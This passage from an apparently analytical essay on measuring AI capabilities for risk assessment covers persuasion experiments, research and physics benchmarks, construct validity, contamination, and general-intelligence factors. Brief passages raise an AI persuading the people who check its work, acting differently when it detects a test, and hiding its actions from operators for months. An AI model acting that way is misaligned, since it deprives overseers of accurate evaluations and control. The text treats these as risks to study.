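| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

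The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters partly because it was faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. As with any competence, whether AI is more persuasive than an expert depends on the resources it may use. An assessor should usually look at the result without limits on speed and length, since a scammer would have no reason to slow the AI down.

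Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Human canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence, though they were typing and may be better in person.

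The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

#### Persuasion and accuracy

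The groups of persuaders, human and AI, that made more factual claims per conversation changed people's minds more. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no connection with the share of claims that were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

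This is good evidence that audiences don't punish inaccuracy, but it doesn't show that persuasive AI has to be inaccurate. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. It is also uncertain whether the number of claims causes the persuasion, because slowing the AI down changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims.

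The persuasion experiments are most relevant to misuse, such as political manipulation and fraud. They also matter for loss of control, because an AI system could try to persuade the people who are supposed to check its work. But getting someone to agree more with a policy is very different from getting them to hand over a password or ignore a safety rule, and researchers can't ethically test some of the worst cases. Researchers also pay participants to stay in the conversation, whereas a real campaign first has to get people to listen. Someone who already knows and trusts the persuader may also react quite differently from a stranger.

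### Judgment in research

Scientific ability includes choosing a problem, designing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design and interpret experiments in AI research. To separate this from programming skill, it divides the work between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is the same model in every trial, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher uses the report to plan the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours on a single high-end chip or five days have passed.

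The eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model. A program scores each result on data that the Researcher never sees. Twenty-four human experts also did the tasks with the same Coder and limits, and at least two attempted each one. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

The main measure is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3. Because there were only eight tasks, the range of uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1, the experts' level. The model's attempts cost about $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

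How fast the models are improving depends on what one measures. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Both figures describe the same models doing the same tasks. Someone who uses the compute multiplier to forecast how quickly AI could improve itself will therefore predict much faster progress than someone who uses the quality of the final result.

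Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with anything new. They had another AI model sort 540 submissions by whether they followed a standard recipe, combined existing methods, changed one, or included a part that didn't exist in the literature. None included such a part, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent a method, or the tasks may not require it.

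The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Two of the models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated these refusals as missing data instead of failures, which fits Harding and Sharadin's point that a refusal is poor evidence of inability.

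In TasteVal the Researcher can ask for a score at any time, whereas scientists often have to work out for themselves whether they are making progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure the drop was real. They also gave the models the problems, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

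Most researchers work with AI models instead of leaving them to work alone, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial of one way to measure how much the models help. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The trial compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

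These measures matter for loss of control because AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to notice and fix problems. They also matter for misuse if the same judgment carries over to fields such as biology, which TasteVal doesn't test.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests a later stage of research, in which a scientist already knows exactly what to calculate. Its organisers include Raju and Netrapalli, who proposed that models' mistakes come from steady noise. The organisers asked specialists for unpublished problems whose answers were easy to check and hard to guess, and collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a leading expert in exactly the right field about a day or less. Many were made by changing part of a published calculation. For example, one requires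 the four-dimensional equivalent of a result about black holes in five dimensions.

Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, which makes formulas awkward to mark automatically. Chandra and colleagues therefore gave a value for each quantity and asked for a number. They sometimes included quantities that weren't needed. The agents could search the web and write programs, but got no hints.

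OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, for less than $3 each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and three cheaper models solved between 21 and 34. Each agent tried the set only once, and even if the problems were a random sample, a score of 49 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to almost 100%. Without web access, Astra still solved 46. Chandra and colleagues conclude that it has memorised much of the research literature, because some problems depend on formulas a person would have to look up.

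Memory alone doesn't explain the score. On the black hole problem, two of the weaker models found the right paper but copied its five-dimensional formulas, which give the wrong answer in four dimensions. To solve the problem, a model has to change the right parts of a remembered calculation. Some of the specialists had used AI to help solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked, but leaks seem unlikely to explain 49 correct answers.

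At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the specialists rechecked them, they found that the errors were in their own solutions and Astra had been right each time. The results helped to correct the standard, as happened with early thermometers. The marking may still be slightly generous, because nobody would have had a reason to recheck an answer if Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake.

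*PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, points out that a correct number doesn't prove that the argument behind it was sound. That matters less to someone who only wants the number than to a physicist who wants to build on the argument, which is why TheoPhysEval is relevant to misuse. A person without the training for a specialist's calculation can now buy one for a few dollars. But making a weapon takes much more than calculation, and TheoPhysEval includes no laboratory work.

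Chandra and colleagues don't think their results show that AI can do physics research by itself. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original one is too hard. When asked to suggest new problems, agents tend to focus on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't put numbers on these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

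### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Mathematicians write them so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step automatically.

Suppose someone wants to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number, where "even" means twice some whole number. If a = 2m and b = 2n, the prover has to supply a whole number that gives a + b when doubled. The kernel accepts a proof that supplies m + n, after checking that 2(m + n) = a + b, but rejects one that supplies m × n. The check is the same whether the proof comes from a professor or a machine, and it doesn't depend on how confident or well written the explanation is.

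Chandra and colleagues mention a much harder case, the "dying percolation conjecture", among the important open problems that AI agents have recently solved. The conjecture concerns an endless grid of pipes, each of which is open with probability p and otherwise blocked. When p is low, water poured in at any point can spread only a finite distance. Above a critical value of p, some of the open pipes form an endless network. The conjecture says that no such network exists exactly at the critical value. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions and in eleven or more, but not in three. The new proof covers every dimension from two upwards, and J. Leder has written a guide to the Lean version.

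We can know the theorem is true without knowing whether the agents understood percolation. The proof is also better evidence of ability than a high score on an old examination, because the agents can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. For the same reason, Block's machine, which looks up all its replies, couldn't have produced it.

However, one proof doesn't show how often the agents would succeed at similar problems, and they may have failed many times before finding it. When a program can reject every faulty proof, even an agent that is usually wrong can be useful to someone who can afford to run it long enough. To measure a success rate, assessors would have to give the agents a set of open problems chosen in advance and count how many they solved.

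People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can lead to infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. A proof checker can confirm that result even if the intended question was about a fluid with no outside force.

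An agent that can prove theorems could do harm by finding a flaw in the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. An attacker could check such a flaw as easily as a proof, by seeing whether it unlocked a message. Other dangerous work, such as designing a new virus that spreads, has no such check. The agent would have no program to test whether the virus would spread, so its success with proofs is much weaker evidence that it could design such a virus.

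## What a test result shows about danger, and where theory is still needed

A test result shows what a system did on tasks that the testers chose. Risk depends on what the system will do later, often in conditions nobody has tested. An assessor therefore needs a reason to expect the system to behave in new cases as it did in the tests. The most serious objection to the weak competence claim is that this reason must come from a theory of how the system works, and that people who asked for a definition of intelligence wanted such a theory all along.

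Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise, so every emerald examined so far is also grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

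The same AI test result can fit several plausible explanations of what a model can do. A model that answers a set of legal questions correctly may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the relevant text or resemble ones from familiar sources. Asking it more questions of the same kind won't show which. The difference would soon become clear to a lawyer who needed the model to find and cite the current law.

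Theory can mislead people too. Reynolds mentions companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources), on the theory that looking up real documents before answering would prevent them. When Magesh and colleagues tested the tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

A tester can avoid the objection by claiming nothing beyond the test itself. In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test". The US Army had tested large numbers of men during the First World War, and the public was alarmed to learn that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring replied that the figure described only the capacity to do well in such tests. He called his definition narrow and meant it as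 a starting point, which psychologists could extend by finding out what else the scores correlated with.

People who quote only Boring's slogan, that intelligence is what the tests test, leave out what makes the scores useful. Boring mentions that some competent army surgeons had low scores. By the slogan's definition those scores can't be wrong, but a hospital can't use them to decide who can operate until someone has compared them with how well people perform surgery. A year earlier, the journalist Walter Lippmann had made a similar complaint in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), where he asked readers to imagine a one-hour test that was supposed to measure every man's athletic capacity for his whole career.

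The physicist Percy Bridgman later generalized Boring's idea into operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), this view grew partly out of his laboratory work. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and at those pressures every existing gauge broke down. He had to invent new gauges and ask what "pressure" meant where the old ones no longer worked. Bridgman held that two ways of measuring give two concepts, though scientists may use one name for both if the results agree wherever both methods work. Most philosophers now think operationalism is too extreme.

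Bridgman's caution is still useful for AI. METR had to write harder tasks when the old ones became too easy for models. It can put results from both sets of tasks on one scale only if the two sets give similar time horizons for models that both can measure. Even then, the scale wouldn't automatically extend to a task such as hiding from human operators for a year.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how psychologists could claim more than Boring did and still test their claims against evidence. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is said to measure, and a construct is an attribute that people can't observe directly, such as anxiety.

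"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no connection.) Someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms after exams doesn't need to know what the test measures. But a counsellor may have to predict how a student will cope with a new situation for which nobody has measured a correlation. It then matters whether the test measures anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures ambition, the scores should be a worse guide to how students react to a threat unrelated to their studies, such as losing money, and researchers can check whether they are.

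AI researchers often skip such checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and picked out 445 that introduced tests of language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed them:

- 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
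- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The review covers articles up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so it may not describe the tests that developers now use for dangerous abilities.

A test can miss part of what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams written for students without calculators, which use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such an exam therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Repeating the exam wouldn't reveal the problem, because a benchmark can produce the same score each time and still cover too little of the ability, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

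Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such problems in the scores themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for their main analysis. If the benchmarks' names are accurate, two tests of reasoning should rank the models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge do, but often they didn't. In one analysis, having the same answer and scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as being about the same thing.

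One benchmark in the study, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or just bad at working out what follows from a sentence. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on the reasoning tests than to their ranking on other tests of bias. A better score may therefore show only that a new model reasons better, yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release one.

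The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. The tests may be poor, or models that are good at one may really tend to be good at the other. Desai and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

Some dangerous abilities have no public tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Some developers and government institutes test for such abilities privately, but nobody can tell from a model's public scores whether it has them.

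#### How much theory an assessor needs

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should begin with a theory. A nomological network is a map of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. For reasoning, it might include the prediction that good reasoners also have good working memory. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either a test is faulty or the theory is wrong about models. Freiesleben would start with the best-supported theory of human abilities but accepts that it may have to change.

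Reynolds thinks people can check a particular prediction without deciding whether a model can reason, which supports the weak competence claim. To find out whether a model can break into hospital networks, an assessor can build copies of a varied sample of those networks and let the model try. If the sample is good, the assessor needs statistics more than a theory of intelligence.

However, nobody can take a sample of attempts to overpower humanity. For a danger like that, the assessor has to reason from general abilities, which is what Freiesleben's networks are for. The critic is therefore right that some predictions need theory, and the need is greatest where the possible harm is worst. But that doesn't mean a settled definition has to come first. Cronbach and Meehl expected researchers to start with a vague concept and improve it, as happened with temperature. Psychologists first valued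 the Binet intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists looked for something other than low intelligence that was holding the child back.

### How scores mislead

A model may have seen the test questions during training, which researchers call contamination. According to Bean and colleagues, models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind than on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, probably because of contamination. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, since test questions spread across the web. Developers also tend to keep whatever methods raise scores on a popular test, and these may help less elsewhere. The usual precaution is to keep questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published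 only 112 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam.

Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, the opposite of contamination's effect. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through good instructions, tools and time to reason. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's faster models, scored 8.0% with reasoning turned off and 44.7% at high effort by Kelly and colleagues' standard of sixteen right answers out of sixteen. The effect of effort also depends on the subject, so someone who compared settings only on vision questions could wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the effort of the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

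A low score therefore shows only that the model failed with the methods the testers tried. Before relying on the score to rule out misuse, an assessor should ask whether attackers might try harder, or whether someone might find a better method after the model's release.

A system can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The software didn't need to understand what a test was. Similarly, a language model might detect signs that a task is artificial and act more cautiously or perform worse than it would in real use. AI testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't safely recreate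 the most dangerous situations, so they may also need to study what happens inside the model.

Finally, success can be brittle, meaning that it disappears when a detail changes. Suppose a riddle asks how a farmer can get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for all of them. A model that replies with the seven crossings from the traditional riddle is wrong, because one crossing is enough. Kelly and colleagues estimate that in 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise. Another AI model sorted the mistakes, so the figure is approximate. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent these errors, because a new question can still resemble an old one.

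Some of these problems raise scores and others lower them, so an assessor can't correct for them all by adding a standard safety margin. To tell which way a score is likely to be wrong, the assessor needs to know something about how the developers trained the model and how the testers ran the test.

### Ceiling and floor

Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, the best it can do over several attempts, from its floor, what it does every time. They designed Humanity's First Exam to measure the floor because most benchmarks measure a single attempt or the best of several.

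They kept only questions that at least three out of four people could answer, typically in about a minute. Each question has four versions, which together they call a family. The versions differ in details, such as names or layout, that were meant to leave the difficulty the same. The table gives the results for four of the 18 models. Its last two columns show the chance that a model gets at least one answer right, and the chance that it gets every answer right, in sixteen attempts at one family.

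| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 100% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra score almost the same at their best, but Opus scores much lower at its worst. It is less than seven points behind on a single try and 29 points behind when every answer has to be right. Some of that gap comes from refusals, because Opus refused to answer 1.6% of the time and a single refusal counts as a failure for the whole family.

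Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mostly fail to use it consistently. The evidence for this is mixed. One right answer in sixteen is weak evidence of ability, especially on questions with few plausible answers, which a model could get right by luck. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect floor came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which looks more like inability than inconsistency.

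### When one success is enough

Whether the ceiling or the floor matters more depends on the danger. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

Someone using AI for fraud can send thousands of messages and often needs only one to succeed. Most people who aren't fooled will just delete the message, and the money from one victim may cover the cost of the rest. Testers who report only the average success rate could miss this danger. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave. The models could do the tasks, but a single attempt would usually have failed.

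However, the formula can exaggerate the danger because failures are often not independent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time on a single try. If it had the same chance on every question, it would get at least one right answer in four tries 99% of the time. The actual figure was 83.6%, because it repeatedly got some questions wrong. Repeated attempts help an attacker only with tasks that the model sometimes gets right. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked, and must survive the failures. A forger can inspect a hundred fake signatures and use the best one, but someone mixing explosives may be killed by the first mistake.

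The risk of accidents, such as a misread prescription, usually depends on a system's worst performance. The risk of losing control could depend on its worst or its best performance. An AI system that had to hide its actions from its operators for months would need to be very reliable, since one slip might expose it. But if thousands of copies were running and nobody noticed most of the failures, occasional success might be enough.

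### Strange failures and high scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, warn against judging a system by a single striking result, as people often do. A bizarre failure doesn't by itself show that a system lacks great ability, and an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has broad ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of bizarre failure is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier badly mislabels it. It might label a strawberry as a toy poodle. Some critics conclude that such programs have learned nothing real about strawberries. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people, and nobody takes this as proof that people aren't intelligent. We should expect a different kind of system to have different blind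 spots.

Kelly and colleagues found something similar when they compared people with models. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76% correct) and best on vision (84%). Models showed the reverse order, scoring 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on vision. People answered a larger set of questions than the models, so only the order is comparable. People also made some mistakes that might seem absurd by a machine's standards. Three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

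The warning about high scores follows from the same differences. A person who does well on an IQ test can probably also read a map, because these abilities tend to go together in people, but we can't assume that they do in a machine.

An odd failure can matter to a risk assessment. If a model that controls a car mistakes a strawberry for a poodle, its passengers have reason to worry about what else it might misidentify, however intelligent it is. But an odd failure is poor evidence of safety, because a model that can't count coffee mugs may still be able to find flaws in software. A high score in one field doesn't prove that a model has related abilities, but it is a good reason to test for them.

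### What "understanding" adds

An assessor can say that a model "understands" a certain kind of security flaw without claiming that the model is conscious. The word can mean that the model has a method that works wherever the flaw occurs, including in programs unlike any in its training data. Testers can check this hypothesis about how far the model's success will generalise.

Suppose a model has broken into ten practice networks that all contain the same kind of flaw. Testers could then try three changes:

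1. They rename the files and machines but leave the flaw alone. The model should still succeed.
2. They put the same kind of flaw into software that the model has never seen. A model that understands the flaw should often find it, while one that has memorised an attack should fail.
3. They repair the flaw in one of the original networks. A model that understands the flaw should notice that it has gone and look for another way in, while one that relies on familiar appearances will probably repeat the old attack.

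The result would matter to anyone deciding whether to release the model. Updating known software may be enough to stop a model that has only memorised attacks on it, but will leave many other targets exposed to a model that can find the same flaw in new programs.

Testers may misjudge which changes are important, as happened in Humanity's First Exam. The people who wrote and checked one family of four questions about spatial relations thought all four versions required the same skill. Yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three drew only 11 between them. If a seemingly trivial change can make most models fail, they may also be unaffected by one that looks important to people. Testers therefore have to find out by experiment which cases are alike for a model.

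Even a model that passed all three tests would have shown only that it understands the flaw in practice networks. That is a good reason to expect it to succeed on other networks with the same flaw, but a weaker one when a network's owners are watching for intruders, because none of the tests included anyone trying to stop it.

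## One measure of intelligence or many separate competences

If every AI system could be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, risk assessors would need to do much less testing. A high rank would be a reason to expect a system to do well at dangerous tasks, including ones it had not been tested on. Without such a scale, assessors have to test competences separately or find out which ones tend to occur together.

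### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the best-known attempt at a single scale. They compared many psychologists' definitions and took the common core to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
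- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the rewards set the goal.
- E contains every environment that follows computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

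In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time, and an agent that always guesses two will be right a quarter of the time. If a perfect record earned a total reward of 1, V would be 0.5 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, and each extra bit of K halves the weight. They wanted to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

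This has a large effect on the scores. Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 5 bits and the other 15. The simpler one would count 1,024 times as much. An agent that earned 0.6 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other would score 0.0188 overall. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simpler environment and a perfect 1 in the other would score 0.0157. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) identifies the same problem with the full formula, since almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. A risk assessor would want to give the most weight to environments where an agent's success does the most harm.

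The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But an environment whose description is 20 bits shorter in one language than in another has about a million times more weight in the first. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that for any computable agent, however stupid, someone can choose a language that brings its score close to the maximum and AIXI's close to the minimum. Such a language puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the favoured agent would do, and never gives any reward again after any other action. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone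 finds a natural choice of programming language, and nobody had.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. No program can calculate K for every environment, so people could only approximate the scores. The formula shows that a precise definition of intelligence doesn't have to mention consciousness or understanding, but it doesn't give an assessor a number to use.

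### Why the choice of weights matters

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but deny that it leads to a single scale. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they consider any way of sorting and weighting them arbitrary. A system that scores 3.56 on one model of intelligence will score very differently on another that is about as plausible.

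The problem appears with as few as three competences. In this invented example, the last two columns give each system's average under different weights.

| System | Planning | Persuasion | Science | Equal weights | Persuasion 0.6, the others 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 58 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 50 | 66.7 | 76 |

A is more intelligent if the competences are weighted equally, but B is if persuasion counts for more. Further testing of A and B would not settle which weights are right.

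But someone with a particular purpose can often give a reason for their weights. A bank worried about fraud has good reason to weight persuasion heavily, and can conclude that B is the greater danger to its customers without deciding whether B is more intelligent. And if one system is better at everything, it ranks first whatever the weights. So the practical importance of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument depends on how often the ranking of systems changes from one competence to another. They say that a single scale loses more information when abilities are weakly correlated.

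### How closely AI competences go together

Several groups have measured these correlations in language models and found them strong. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a measure that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

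Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed July 2026 scores for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. All twelve benchmarks correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for the pattern of scores. The largest factor made up 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on ten benchmarks, where one factor accounted for 75% of all the variation. Both studies took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they aren't fully independent.

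Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The common factor, which psychologists call g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

The figures are higher in AI partly because the studies mix old models with new ones. Among schoolchildren of all ages, taller children know more words, but only because older children are taller and have had longer to learn. Similarly, a model from 2026 beats a model from 2023 at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations between benchmarks when the data cover many years. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to show how large the true reduction is.

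The correlations persist, however. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. Removing the trend over time lowered the average correlation between benchmarks only from 0.82 to 0.71. A model that was unusually good at mathematics for its date was usually also good at programming for its date.

There are also signs of specialisation. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, much smaller component, which was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at working as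 agents but poor at vision and mathematics, a combination common in Anthropic's Claude models. Zhu found that three factors predicted a model's scores on tests of paid work slightly better than a single average, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. But this advantage depended on the statistical method, and some methods that fitted the data less well gave the opposite result.

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three, and another by Ilić and Gignac that found a single general ability. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicts arise mainly because researchers test different models on different, rather narrow sets of benchmarks.

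*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on one scale of capability but says that a single number can't fully describe them. That seems right. A general score gives a good first estimate of how a language model will do on another benchmark, but it doesn't replace running that benchmark when a mistake would be serious. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. Such an index could therefore miss a dangerous system, such as a model that could design toxins but couldn't write an essay.

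### Why nobody has to want a dangerous competence

When Krakovna proposed saying "capabilities" instead of "intelligence", some readers objected that a list of capabilities leaves something out. Someone who hears that AI could become dangerous because it is good at planning, science and deception may ask why anyone would build a machine that is good at deception, because the list makes deception sound optional. The word "intelligence" suggests that a machine good at solving problems in general will be able to deceive people whether or not anyone wanted it to.

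For example, if feints help to win chess games, a program that gets better at winning may learn to use them without anyone teaching it to mislead its opponent.

The objection is right that a bare list explains nothing, but the word "intelligence" doesn't explain much either. The feints arose because the training rewarded winning and feints helped to win. An assessor can say this without using the word "intelligence", and can then look for other dangerous competences that would help a system do whatever its developers reward. Another reader gave the simpler answer that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is good at everything.

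Krakovna expected such competences to improve together, and the benchmark correlations partly support this. Krakauer mentions several possible reasons for the correlations, including a shared mechanism inside the models, overlapping training data, and developers who work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. If a shared mechanism is responsible, a dangerous competence that nobody worked on should improve along with the rest, but it may not if developers simply work on everything that has a popular benchmark. Researchers can't tell which is true from the existing correlations, because these come almost entirely from abilities that developers wanted. They could find out by testing successive models on tasks that no developer has trained for.

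### The same evidence, different risks

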